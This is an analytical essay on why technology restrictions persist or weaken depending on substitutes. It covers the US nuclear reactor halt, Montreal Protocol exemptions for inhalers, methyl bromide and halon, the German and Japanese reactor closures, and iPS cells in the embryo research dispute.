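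In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) report some direct evidence of lobbying. They matched campaign donations to votes in Congress from 1979 to 2014. They estimate that donations from fossil fuel firms rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle, though the estimate is imprecise. They also compared each member's own record over time. Before Chernobyl, members who received more fossil fuel money cast, if anything, fewer anti-nuclear votes. Afterwards they cast more, and the shift was larger on close votes. Newspapers that had carried more fossil fuel advertising also published more anti-nuclear articles in the months after the accident.

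The fossil fuel companies' lobbying came too late to stop US reactor orders, which had ended several years before Chernobyl. At most, it helped keep them from resuming. Like DuPont when it backed controls on CFCs, these companies sold the alternative and stood to gain from the restriction.

### The revival of 2007 to 2017

If abundant gas was keeping reactors out of the market, a shortage should have brought them back. By the mid-2000s power companies had built so many gas plants that the price of gas had quadrupled. Congress passed loan guarantees and tax credits for reactors in 2005, and many people expected Congress to limit carbon emissions soon. In September 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over safety regulation in 1974, received its first application for a new reactor in almost three decades. Davis counts 16 applications for 24 reactors over the following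 year.

Then drillers learned to extract gas cheaply from shale by fracking, or breaking up the rock with high-pressure fluid. The price power companies paid for gas fell from $9.30 per thousand cubic feet in 2008 to $3.50 in 2017, according to EconoFact's *Why are Coal and Nuclear Power in Trouble?*. The financial crisis flattened demand for electricity, the carbon bill stalled in the Senate, and in March 2011 the Fukushima accident in Japan revived safety fears.

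Companies gave various reasons for giving up on new reactors, but low gas prices and weak demand were recurring ones. NRG Energy left the South Texas project in April 2011 and wrote off $331 million, mainly because of low gas prices in Texas but also because of Fukushima. Later that year, Exelon judged that shale gas had made a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland "utterly uneconomic," by a factor of about two. Duke Energy suspended its plans for two reactors at Shearon Harris in North Carolina because it expected demand to be low for 15 years. In Florida, Duke announced 2,745 megawatts of gas plants in place of the reactors it had planned for Levy County.

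Cheap gas even closed some operating reactors, because gas plants usually set the wholesale price of electricity. The owner of the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin shut it in 2013, with 20 years left on its license, after failing to find a buyer.

Companies began building only four of the reactors proposed in those years, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. Power Magazine's *Is Cheap Gas Killing Nuclear Power?* (2013) compared Vogtle with a gas plant that had just opened at Cape Canaveral in Florida. The gas plant cost $900 million for 1,250 megawatts, or about $720 per kilowatt. Vogtle was then expected to cost about $15 billion for 2,234 megawatts, or about $6,700 per kilowatt. Reactor fuel is much cheaper than gas, which narrows the gap over a plant's lifetime, but investors have to raise the construction money first.

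Both nuclear projects used Westinghouse's AP1000 design and began construction in 2013 under state laws that let the owners charge customers in advance. Both were late and over budget when Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017. That July the South Carolina owners abandoned their project with the work about two-thirds done. Santee Cooper, the state-owned utility with a 45% share, had already spent $4.7 billion and estimated that the completed project would cost it $8 billion plus $3.4 billion in interest. It cited uncertain costs, doubts about tax credits, a lower demand forecast and a political landscape that had "reduced the urgency for emissions-free base-load generation."

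Georgia kept building its Vogtle reactors. The chairman of the state's utility regulator told Michigan Public's *How The Dream Of America's 'Nuclear Renaissance' Fizzled* that Georgia Power had more customers to share the cost. Vogtle's owners also had $8.3 billion in federal loan guarantees and later received $3.7 billion more, while V.C. Summer had applied for a guarantee without success. The Vogtle reactors joined the grid in 2023 and 2024, after their estimated cost had risen from $14 billion to more than $30 billion. Both projects faced the same federal safety rules and the same national market for cheap gas, so the outcomes differed mostly because of how much loss the owners, their customers and the government were willing to bear.

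### Was it a restriction at all?

If reactors were simply too expensive and the country didn't need them, nobody restrained anything, and we can learn little from the case about how substitutes affect restrictions. This view is close to correct for the revival. The NRC licensed ten reactors at six sites (South Texas, Fermi, Levy County, William States Lee, North Anna and Turkey Point) that the companies did not build. A company that has permission to build and doesn't is responding to costs or demand. Applications also rose and fell with the price of gas, while safety rules stayed much the same, at least until Fukushima.

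The 1970s and 1980s are harder to judge, because regulation helped make reactors expensive. The NRC changed its safety codes while plants were under construction, so some owners had to redesign theirs. Nivola cites one estimate that standards adopted after Three Mile Island accounted for as much as 60% of the capital cost of plants completed after 1979.

Whether regulation made nuclear power more expensive than coal depends on its share of construction costs. A 2003 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which Nivola quotes, put the lifetime cost of electricity at 6.7 cents per kilowatt-hour from a new reactor and 4.2 cents from a new coal plant. Construction made up about two-thirds of the nuclear figure, or 4.5 cents. By a rough calculation, if regulation accounted for 60% of that, a reactor without the added rules would have produced electricity for about 4.0 cents,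 slightly less than coal. If regulation accounted for 30%, the figure would have been about 5.4 cents, still well above coal. The break-even share is about 56%, near the top of what anyone in this debate claims. The calculation mixes estimates from different decades, so it isn't conclusive, but it suggests that regulation alone probably didn't decide the outcome.

Reactor costs also rose in countries with friendlier regulators, such as France. American coal plants became more expensive to build in the same period, partly because of environmental rules and partly because of a fall in construction workers' productivity that economists could not explain. To separate the two accounts, a researcher would need to compare similar reactors at the same stage of construction under stricter and looser rules, and then ask whether utilities would have wanted the cheaper ones. Slow demand would still have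 led utilities to cancel many of the orders.

So the halt was partly a restriction and partly a business decision. In the first period, rules and lawsuits raised the cost of a technology that utilities were already abandoning, and coal then made it easy for them to do without new reactors. In the second period, the government offered subsidies and licenses, and competition from gas was the main reason the halt continued.

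### Who paid for the fossil fuel?

Regulated utilities passed construction costs on to their customers, so owners risked little of their own money on either coal plants or reactors as long as regulators approved the spending. Customers sometimes paid for plants that never produced power. After abandoning V.C. Summer, the majority owner planned to recover about $4.9 billion from its customers.

The larger cost fell on people who had no say in the choice. Davis compared the lifetime costs of new plants at about 2010 prices and gave separate estimates of the damage from their pollution. The table below adds the two together, in cents per kilowatt-hour.

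| Cost counted | Nuclear | Coal | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, fuel and operation | 10.5 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| The same, plus carbon dioxide at $25 a ton | 10.5 | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| The same, plus other air pollution | 10.5 | 13.1 | 6.3 |

A utility that built a coal plant instead of a reactor saved 3.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the plant's pollution did 5.7 cents of damage to other people. A gas plant saved 5.3 cents and did 1.1 cents of damage. The pollution figures are averages for existing plants, and a new coal plant would be cleaner. The nuclear figures include a small fee for waste but nothing for accidents or the spread of nuclear weapons. Even so, on these figures gas was a good substitute, because the harm it shifted to others was small compared with what it saved. Coal was cheaper than nuclear only because the plants' owners didn't pay for the damage from their pollution.

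Estimates of the total deaths vary enormously. A study in *Nature Energy*, reported by ZME Science, modeled closing every American reactor and replacing their output with coal, gas and renewables. It estimated that the extra pollution would kill about 5,200 people over a year. The 126 unfinished reactors would have outnumbered today's fleet, so the same reasoning suggests that they would now be saving several thousand lives a year if they had been completed and kept running. They would probably have saved more in the 1980s, when coal plants had fewer pollution controls.

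Makarin and colleagues estimate a much larger loss of 141 million years of life in the United States from the slowdown after Chernobyl, but they warn readers not to take the figure literally. They assume that the country would otherwise have gained 173 more nuclear plants, a number they get by extending the growth in operating reactors before 1986. But that growth came from old orders, and utilities had finished none of the reactors they ordered after 1973. The toll per plant also looks too high. If the loss of 173 plants did twice the damage in the *Nature Energy* study every year for 38 years, it would cause about 400,000 deaths. Each victim would have to lose more than 350 years of life for the total to reach 141 million years.

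Poberejsky and Gex (2024) estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths and 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide emissions. They start from an old goal of 1,000 US reactors by 2000, about twice as many as the country would have needed to meet its average electricity consumption in 2016, so their figures are best read as an upper limit.

A more modest estimate of the avoided emissions counts only the reactors that utilities ordered. In 2010 the country's 104 reactors supplied 20% of its electricity, so another 126 like them would have supplied about 24%, or about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly half of what coal supplied. Replacing that much coal power would have avoided around 0.9 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year, and replacing gas about 0.4 billion. But both figures depend on utilities closing working coal plants to make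 room for the reactors, and Nivola saw little economic reason for them to do so.

The halt also left in place some of the danger it was meant to remove. With few new reactors to replace them, utilities kept old ones running. Makarin and colleagues cite expert estimates that older designs would suffer core damage about 1,000 times in 100 million reactor-years, compared with 3 to 60 times for newer ones. Opponents of new construction may therefore have kept reactors running that were more dangerous than their replacements would have been, though they also limited the total number of reactors.

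### Demand returns

In 2025 gas supplied 40% of American electricity, while nuclear power and coal supplied 17% each. Demand is growing again in some regions, and technology companies have begun to pay for nuclear power directly. Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed for economic reasons in 2019 and should reopen in 2027. Google, Amazon and Meta have signed similar contracts. Unlike the utilities during the long halt, these buyers have a strong reason, and the money, to fight for reactors.

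The government has also shifted to supporting new reactors more decisively than it did in 2005. In May 2025 President Trump signed orders that aim to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 and to have ten large reactors under construction by 2030. He also ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June 2026 the Department of Energy offered up to $17.5 billion in conditional loans to help buy parts for as many as ten AP1000s.

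Much of the progress so far involves restarting old reactors or getting more power out of existing ones. The NRC has licensed construction of two smaller commercial reactors this year, in Wyoming and Tennessee. Large reactors are further off. A project for four AP1000s in Texas was still waiting for its license in October 2026, and the companies hoping to finish V.C. Summer plan to make their final decision in early 2028. In SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again*, Edwin Lyman, a physicist who has long criticized the industry, objects to proposals that would let some developers omit the thick containment structures around their reactors. Speeding up construction that way could bring back some of the risk that the older rules were meant to reduce.

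Gas is still the easier choice for a utility that needs power soon. In February 2026 the Department of Energy closed a $26.5 billion loan package, the largest in its history, with subsidiaries of Southern Company. Southern also owns Georgia Power, the largest owner of the Vogtle nuclear plant. The loans will help pay for 5,300 megawatts of new gas plants and 345 megawatts of extra output from existing reactors.

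## What happens when a substitute is missing or runs short?

Coal and gas made it easy for Americans to do without new reactors. If cheap alternatives keep restrictions in place, a restriction should weaken where users have no alternative or the one they rely on runs short. The Montreal Protocol allows a fairly clean comparison, because the same governments applied the same treaty to uses with and without substitutes. Germany and Japan are a harder test of this idea, because Germany went on closing reactors and Japan kept reactors off the grid when replacement fuel was expensive.

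### Inhalers

In 1992, the treaty's members made the lack of a substitute a formal ground for exemption. Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use of a banned chemical is "essential" only if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible, acceptable alternative exists. Even then, a country may produce or import the chemical only if users have cut their needs as far as they economically can and existing stocks are inadequate. Governments apply for a quantity in advance, the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reviews the request, and the members vote.

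Most of the CFCs exempted this way went into inhalers for asthma and other lung diseases. When developed countries stopped using CFCs in other aerosols in 1996, patients had no CFC-free inhalers, according to *Complete phase-out of ozone-depleting CFCs* (2016) by APCTT, a UN technology centre. The table shows the tonnes that the members approved. The figures come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* and, for the farm fumigant methyl bromide, from TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) and a later decision on 2025.

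| Year | CFCs, essential uses (tonnes) | Methyl bromide, critical uses (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 | Not yet banned |
| 2000 | 8,367 | Not yet banned |
| 2005 | 3,321 | 16,050 |
| 2010 | 2,488 | 3,867 |
| 2015 | 258 | 745 |
| 2018 | 0 | 245 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2.85 |

CFC exemptions for inhalers had fallen to 682 tonnes by 2009. They jumped in 2010 because the ban reached developing countries, where inhaler makers were years behind in switching to substitutes. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* lists 972 tonnes for China that year and 344 for India.

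Regulators withdrew exemptions once patients had alternatives. By 2005, two CFC-free inhalers containing albuterol, a common drug for opening the airways, had been on the American market for more than three years. The US drug regulator judged them satisfactory and banned sales of albuterol inhalers with CFCs after the end of 2008 (FDA 2005). American exemptions fell from 1,902 tonnes of CFCs in 2005 to 282 in 2009.

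The rule tied exemptions to the availability of substitutes, so the two were bound to move together to some extent. A better test is whether governments ever stopped a use that had no substitute. The closest case is Primatene Mist, an epinephrine inhaler and the only asthma inhaler that Americans could buy without a prescription. FDA's 2008 notice, *Epinephrine CFC Metered-dose Inhalers*, told users that they would not be able to buy it after 2011. The notice acknowledged that no CFC-free epinephrine inhaler was on the market and that the alternatives required a prescription and cost more.

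Albuterol could treat the same symptoms, so by the FDA's reasoning patients had an alternative. But some people used Primatene because it spared them the cost of seeing a doctor, and for them albuterol lacked much of the benefit. Primatene's manufacturer, Amphastar, paid for a lobbying campaign, and critics argued that inhalers released too little CFC to matter. Some members of Congress tried to overturn or delay the ban but failed (Gaffney, 2014, *OTC Asthma Inhaler Prepares to Return to Market*). The FDA did not approve a reformulated Primatene until November 2018 (Mezher, 2018, *OTC Asthma Inhaler to Return to Market After Seven Years*). So the ban survived a seven-year gap in supply, during which asthma treatment was still available but some people had lost cheap access to it.

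### Strawberries and methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil before planting to kill insects, weeds and diseases. The ban took effect in developed countries in 2005 and in developing countries in 2015, with exemptions for "critical" uses. The standard for an exemption was looser than for CFCs and did not require that anyone's health depend on the chemical. As quoted in EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, it required a country to show that losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption" and that growers had no feasible alternative suited to their crops and circumstances.

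Countries requested exemptions for 18,704 tonnes for 2005 and received 16,050 tonnes, 60% of it for the United States. The exemptions then shrank to almost nothing, but at very different speeds for the same crop. Spanish strawberry growers were allowed 556 tonnes in 2005 and less than a tenth of a tonne in 2007. American strawberry growers were allowed 2,053 tonnes in 2005, 1,476 in 2007 and 232 in 2016. The European Union received no exemptions after 2008.

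Local differences in soil, pests and pesticide approvals could explain part of this gap, but are unlikely to explain all of it. "Feasible" includes economically feasible, so a government willing to let its growers pay more will conclude sooner that they have alternatives.

The falling figures also overstate how fast farmers switched. As TEAP warns, growers could draw on old stocks while their governments requested smaller exemptions. American companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2004 and 9,974 in 2005, and the 2005 stock was larger than the country's whole exemption for that year.

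The last exemption went to a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Nurseries elsewhere had found other treatments, but the island's government would not allow the main alternative fumigants because it feared they would contaminate the groundwater, and growing the plants without soil was expensive to scale up. The nursery therefore lacked a substitute partly because of a second restriction. It received 2.85 tonnes for 2025, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* records Canada's commitment not to ask for another exemption. No country applied for one in 2026.

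### The exemption nobody has to renew

Another exemption for methyl bromide has hardly shrunk. The treaty does not limit the use of methyl bromide on traded goods, either for quarantine, to keep out foreign pests, or for routine treatment before shipment. Countries used about 8,000 tonnes this way in 2024, according to TEAP's *Progress Report* (2026), half the amount of critical-use exemptions at their peak. The concentration of methyl bromide in the air had been falling, but the decline has slowed or stopped since 2019.

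A lack of substitutes doesn't explain most of this methyl bromide use. TEAP considers several alternatives for pre-shipment treatment, including heat, irradiation and other fumigants, to be safer and at least as effective, though some quarantine pests may require methyl bromide for a long time. New Zealand cut its use from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 in 2024. It tightened its emission limits, which made methyl bromide fumigation more expensive, and exporters began stripping the bark from logs or treating them with phosphine in ships' holds. They also moved some of the methyl bromide fumigation to India, so part of the reduction only shifted emissions there.

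Only one of the two exemptions requires proof that there is no substitute. A strawberry grower's government had to show repeatedly that nothing else would work, and a panel of specialists checked the claim. Log shipments are exempt without that proof, so an exemption that began because there was no substitute can continue long after substitutes arrive.

It can also attract other uses. The United States classifies some soil treatment in plant nurseries as quarantine, while other countries treated the same practice as a controlled use and ended it. Up to 1,476 tonnes of the gas went to American nurseries under this label in 2009. The label was a workaround because the gas and the damage it caused were the same.

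### Halon and the value of a stockpile

Halons are fire-extinguishing gases that damage the ozone layer more than CFCs do. In 1993 the members of the Montreal Protocol decided that developed countries needed no new halon for the following year. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/14* explains that most uses had alternatives and that banked and recycled halon would cover the rest. Russia later received small exemptions, the last in 2000.

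More than thirty years after the ban on halon 1301, aircraft still depend on it to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. Airlines have been able to tolerate the ban because they could buy halon that other users no longer needed. This stockpile has served in place of a substitute, but it is shrinking. TEAP estimated the halon available for such uses at 15,500 tonnes in 2015 and 7,620 in 2022, and now expects it to run out in about 2035, give or take four years. Some owners have destroyed halon to earn carbon credits, and thieves steal cylinders from ships on their way to be scrapped.

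Pressure to relax the ban has grown as halon supplies have shrunk. In 2025 the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization encouraged countries to manage the remaining stocks, including by applying for an essential-use exemption for cargo holds. If the treaty's members agreed, manufacturers could make new halon for aircraft, decades after the ban took effect. The assembly also asked for a new deadline for halon-free cargo systems in new aircraft designs, to replace one set for about 2024.

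American regulators have conditionally approved a possible replacement, a blend of carbon dioxide and the compound 2-BTP, for aircraft engines and cargo bays. But a European proposal to restrict PFAS, a large class of persistent fluorine chemicals, would cover 2-BTP. The current draft exempts hand-held aircraft extinguishers for 12 years but does not exempt the cargo blend. If Europe adopts the draft unchanged, the PFAS restriction could remove a substitute that another restriction depends on.

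### Germany closes its last reactors

Germany had planned to replace its reactors mainly with wind and solar power, backed by coal and gas plants. Russia supplied 55% of Germany's imported gas in 2021. In the summer of 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia cut deliveries through the Nord Stream pipeline in steps and then stopped them. The average wholesale price of electricity rose from about €97 per megawatt-hour in 2021 to about €235 in 2022.

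Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 were the three reactors still running, and the law required them to close by the end of 2022. The Free Democrats, one of the three governing parties, wanted to keep them until 2024. The Greens, who grew partly out of the anti-nuclear movement, would agree only to keep two of them in reserve for a short time. In October Chancellor Olaf Scholz overruled both parties and ordered that all three be allowed to run until 15 April 2023. Parliament changed the law accordingly but did not let the owners load fresh fuel, and the reactors closed on that date.

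In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that April, 59% of respondents called the closure wrong and 34% called it right. The phase-out survived anyway, partly because keeping the reactors required a new law, and a party that the government depended on opposed one. The owners had also spent a decade preparing to close the plants. They had ordered no fuel for later years, and new fuel would take at least a year to arrive. Regulators had excused the plants from a safety review due in 2019 because they were so close to shutting down. In 2021 the government had settled the utilities' claims over the phase-out for about €2.4 billion.

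The reactors were also a poor replacement for the gas Germany had lost. They produced about 33 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 6% of the country's supply, while Germany burned about 1,000 terawatt-hours of gas, mostly for heating and industry. Even if all their output had replaced electricity from gas plants that were 50% efficient, it would have saved only 66 terawatt-hours of gas, or about 7% of use. The real saving would have been smaller, because reactors also displace coal and imported power. There is therefore reason to doubt that keeping the reactors would have solved the gas crisis, but that doesn't justify closing them, since their low-emission electricity was still worth having.

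Meanwhile Germany found other, costly alternatives. It brought coal plants back from reserve, opened its first terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG) in December 2022, and used less gas. Electricity averaged about €95 per megawatt-hour in 2023, close to its level two years earlier, so the worst of the shortage had passed by the time the reactors closed. Germany's case shows that a restriction can survive a sharp, temporary rise in the cost of its substitute. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if the shortage had lasted for years.

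### Japan keeps its reactors idle

Japan's shortage lasted for years after the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Its 54 reactors had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Japan never banned nuclear power, but reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident local leaders refused to let them restart. By May 2012 none was running. Two reactors at Ohi then ran for about a year, but the country again had no nuclear power from September 2013 until August 2015.

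Utilities burned more coal, oil and especially gas. LNG imports rose from about 70 million tonnes in 2010 to nearly 90 million in 2014. The economy ministry put the extra fuel bill at ¥3.6 trillion for fiscal 2013, roughly ¥28,000 per person. Between fiscal 2010 and 2014, electricity prices rose by about 25% for households and 38% for industry. High oil prices and a weaker yen contributed to these increases, along with the idle reactors. In the summer of 2011, the government also ordered large users around Tokyo and in the northeast to cut their peak demand by 15%.

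These costs created pressure to restart the reactors. The Japanese government that took office at the end of 2012 wanted them back, as did the utilities. But a reactor needed approval under the stricter safety standards of 2013, and by custom its owner also needed the consent of the prefecture's governor. Even then, a court could order a shutdown, as one in Otsu did in 2016 for a running reactor at Takahama. In most polls over more than a decade, more people opposed restarts than supported them.

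Opinion shifted after fuel prices jumped again in 2022. In February 2023 an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found 51% in favour of restarts and 42% against, the first majority in favour in the newspaper's polls since the accident. That year parliament let owners exclude idle years from the 60-year limit on a reactor's life. But restarts remained slow. Ten reactors had restarted by the end of 2021 and 14 by the end of 2024. The fifteenth, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, started in January 2026, more than eight years after it passed its safety review. Owners have retired 21 of the original 54 reactors, and 18 of the 33 still usable were idle after that restart.

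The hardship of doing without a technology seems to matter less when nobody can lift the restriction alone. Japan's government could not restart a reactor without the approval of the regulator and, in practice, the governor, and Germany's government could not keep one open without a majority in parliament. Shortages gave people in both countries a reason to lift the restrictions, but each of those bodies could still block the change. Both countries could also still get electricity from gas, coal and imports, though these were dirty or expensive. An airline that runs out of halon has no such alternative, which may be why the industry is already asking for an exemption.

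## Did induced pluripotent stem cells end the dispute over embryo research?

In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on stem cells taken from human embryos. Six years later, scientists found a way to turn ordinary skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones, which gave American researchers a substitute. President Barack Obama lifted Bush's limits sixteen months after the discovery, even though a good substitute might be expected to make restrictions easier to keep. The substitute became an argument for new limits only in 2026, when the government paused approvals of new embryonic stem cells.

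A stem cell can copy itself and produce more specialized cells. Most stem cells in the adult body are multipotent, meaning they produce only certain types. Those in bone marrow make blood, for example, and doctors have transplanted marrow since the 1950s. A pluripotent cell can in principle produce every type of cell in the body. Researchers hope to use such cells to replace tissue lost to conditions like Parkinson's disease, and to watch in a dish how diseases develop.

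James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998. He used embryos that couples no longer wanted after finishing fertility treatment. About five days after fertilization, an embryo is a hollow ball of cells with a small cluster inside. The outer layer would form the placenta, and the cluster would form the body. A researcher removes the cluster, which destroys the embryo, and grows its cells in a dish, where they keep dividing without specializing. The descendants of one embryo's cells are called a line, and one line can supply laboratories around the world for decades.

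Many opponents of the research believe that an embryo has the same moral standing as any other human being, so destroying one is akin to murder. *The bioethics of stem cell research and therapy* (Hyun, 2010) sets out the usual replies, which are that many religious traditions place full moral standing later in pregnancy and that an embryo will never develop anyway if its parents have decided not to implant it. Almost everyone agreed that losing the ozone layer would be bad, but people disagreed about whether destroying embryos for research was a harm at all. Those who saw nothing wrong with the research had no moral reason to want a substitute.

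### What the United States restricted

*The Stem Cell Debates* (2012), a New Atlantis report by critics of embryo research, stresses that the national dispute was mainly over whether the federal government should fund the work, and that few people proposed to outlaw it. Federal law allowed laboratories to derive new stem cell lines with private or state money.

The Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress passed in 1996 and has kept renewing in its annual spending laws, bars federal funding for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them or puts them at serious risk. Under President Bill Clinton, government lawyers concluded that stem cells are not embryos, so a laboratory could derive a stem cell line with private money and study it with a federal grant. To someone who objects to destroying embryos, that looks like a workaround, because the embryo still dies even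 though private money pays for that step.

The second rule, Bush's policy, allowed federal funding only for research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed on August 9, 2001. Because of the cut-off date, nobody could win federal grants by destroying more embryos, but researchers could still use cells from embryos that had already been destroyed.

Only about 20 of those lines proved usable. Scientists complained that the lines lacked genetic diversity, were accumulating mutations and had grown on mouse cells, which might carry animal viruses. Congress voted to expand the funding in 2006 and 2007, but Bush vetoed both bills. California, New York and Massachusetts set up their own funds, and Harvard researchers used private money to derive new lines, which they distributed widely. The policy made embryonic research slower and more awkward, but states and private funders could still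 pay for work that destroyed embryos.

### The search for another source

In 2005 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised Bush, recommended looking for ways to obtain pluripotent cells without destroying an embryo. It identified four possible sources: embryos that had already died, single cells removed from living embryos without killing them, engineered "embryo-like artifacts," and specialized body cells turned back to an earlier state.

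Researchers soon tried two of these in mice. Robert Lanza's team grew stem cells from single cells separated from eight-cell embryos. Alexander Meissner and Rudolf Jaenisch tried the engineered kind, through altered nuclear transfer. They blocked the gene Cdx2 in an ordinary mouse cell, then moved the cell's DNA into an egg whose own DNA they had removed. The result developed far enough to yield stem cells but could not implant in a womb. William Hurlbut, the council member who had proposed the idea, argued that a human version would be a complex tissue culture, not an embryo.

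The procedure counts as a substitute only if one accepts Hurlbut's description of it. Someone who thinks it creates a disabled embryo will regard it as an unpleasant workaround. Hyun recounts that the stem cell scientist George Daley and others also objected that it would divert time and money from methods already known to work. James Battey, who led the stem cell task force at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, pointed out that developing either technique for people would require research on human embryos. Dickey-Wicker therefore ruled out federal money for both methods, even though they were meant to spare embryos.

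The fourth source avoided this problem because the work could begin with skin.

### How reprogramming works

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes. Skin cells and nerve cells differ because different genes are active in them, and proteins called transcription factors control much of that activity. Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka, at Kyoto University, guessed that the factors keeping embryonic stem cells pluripotent might also make other kinds of cells pluripotent.

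They chose 24 candidate genes, most of them known to matter in mouse embryonic stem cells, and put all 24 into mouse skin cells using retroviruses, which insert genes into a cell's chromosomes. The skin cells also carried a drug-resistance gene that would switch on only if the cell began to behave like an embryonic cell. When the researchers added the drug, ordinary skin cells died, and a few reprogrammed cells survived and formed colonies.

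Takahashi and Yamanaka then repeated the experiment, leaving out one gene each time. If colonies failed to appear, the missing gene was important. This cut the list to ten, and another round cut it to four: Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc. They published the result in 2006 and called the resulting cells induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells.

The four factors gradually silence the genes that maintain a skin cell and activate those that maintain a pluripotent one. Once the cell's own pluripotency genes are active, they keep one another active, and the cell no longer depends on the inserted copies. The process takes weeks, and in the early experiments far fewer than one cell in a hundred completed it.

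In November 2007 Yamanaka's team reported that the same four factors worked in human skin cells. Thomson's team in Wisconsin reported making human iPS cells at the same time, using two of those factors, OCT4 and SOX2, with two other genes, NANOG and LIN28. This combination left out c-Myc, which can cause cancer. Both methods left foreign genes in the chromosomes, where they might cause harmful mutations. Researchers later developed ways to deliver the factors without permanently altering the cell's DNA.

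The American funding limits were a process-based rule that depended on where a cell came from, so they did not cover iPS cells. Replacements for BPA also fell outside the rules, but they still caused the harm those rules were meant to prevent. Making iPS cells from skin, by contrast, destroys no embryo, so they count as a substitute even by the standard of people who oppose embryo research.

### Did the substitute depend on embryos?

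Richard Doerflinger, who worked on pro-life policy for the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, thought scientists had found a morally blameless way to obtain such cells. In *Time to Reprogram the Stem Cell Debate* (2007), he quoted Thomson's statement that the new cells met the criteria for embryonic stem cells except that they did not come from embryos. They could also match a patient's genes exactly, which scientists had been trying to achieve by cloning. Doerflinger expected them to do "as well or better" in any important use. Critics warned that iPS cells might form tumors, but he replied that embryonic cells carried the same risk.

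Doerflinger also retold a story Yamanaka had given the *New York Times*. Yamanaka had looked at an embryo through a microscope in a fertility clinic, thought how little separated it from his daughters, and decided there must be another way.

Defenders of embryonic research described the discovery differently. In an essay republished by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, the writer argued that neither team could have succeeded without human embryonic cells, because researchers had learned from those cells what pluripotency looks like. The writer also cited Thomson's view that the controversy had delayed the discovery by years, during which laboratories destroyed hundreds of embryos to make cell lines, and concluded that the government should expand funding for embryonic cells to improve iPS cells.

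The first of these claims is partly right. Takahashi and Yamanaka found their factors with the help of mouse embryonic cells, which no American rule restricted. Human embryonic cells mattered more for the next step, because researchers had learned from them how to grow and recognize human pluripotent cells. But this past reliance on embryonic cells does not settle whether anyone needs to destroy more embryos. A person could accept the benefits of existing lines and oppose making new ones, which was roughly Bush's position in 2001.

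The claim about delay is harder to test, because the dispute could have both slowed and hastened reprogramming. It restricted money for research that might have led to reprogramming sooner, but it gave scientists a strong reason to look for a method free of political trouble. Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick (2012), in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, suggest that this motive, along with skills learned from working with embryonic stem cells, may have driven the rapid development of iPS cells.

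Researchers adopted iPS cells quickly. In 2001, three years after Thomson's first embryonic lines, they published 12 papers on human embryonic stem cells. In 2010, three years after the first human iPS cells, they published 158 on iPS cells. Christopher Scott of Stanford, Jason Owen-Smith of the University of Michigan and their colleagues, who counted the papers, attributed most of the difference to policy. The comparison cannot show that, because iPS cells are also easier to make and arrived when many laboratories already knew how to handle pluripotent cells. Dugoua could compare CFC substitutes with similar chemicals that the treaty did not affect, but reprogramming was invented only once and has no such comparison. It also began in Kyoto, outside the reach of American funding rules.

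### Did researchers switch?

Scott, Owen-Smith and colleagues examined more than 2,000 papers published between 2007 and 2010 and found that researchers who took up iPS cells kept using embryonic ones, which suggests that the new cells had not simply replaced the old. *Policies aimed at curtailing embryonic stem cell research would also hurt iPS cell research* (Conger, 2011) gives the counts.

| Papers using human iPS cells | 2008 | 2010 |
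|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 158 |
| Also used embryonic cells | 3 (20%) | 98 (62%) |
| Used iPS cells without embryonic cells | 12 | 60 |

Established embryonic stem cell researchers dominated iPS research. In 2008 and 2009, 55 senior authors published papers that used both embryonic and iPS cells, and only 14 published papers using iPS cells alone. Scott and colleagues concluded that cutting off funding for embryonic stem cell research would damage iPS research too, because the same laboratories did both.

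That was a reasonable warning in 2011, but it is weaker evidence of a permanent need. Many of the papers that used both types of cell compared them, and researchers do most of that work while a method is new. Some researchers also told the team that they chose cells based on what they could get funding for, so an established laboratory might have used both types in case the rules changed again.

A 2015 comparison in *Nature Biotechnology* gave more direct evidence on whether the cells themselves differ. Earlier studies had found differences in gene activity, but they often compared cells from different people, whose genes would differ anyway. Konrad Hochedlinger's team at Massachusetts General Hospital turned embryonic stem cells into skin-like cells, then reprogrammed those into iPS cells with the same DNA as the original embryonic cells. After allowing for technical and biological variation,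 the team judged the two types equivalent.

BioEdge's *Is the great stem cell debate over?* took this as a sign that the argument had ended, and noted that a report on the finding in *Science* had attracted no reader comments. Hochedlinger was more careful, saying that not every practical use could control for the same variables and that iPS cells could not yet replace embryonic cells in every situation. His result shows that reprogramming can produce an equivalent cell, but a laboratory still has to check that it has done so in each new line.

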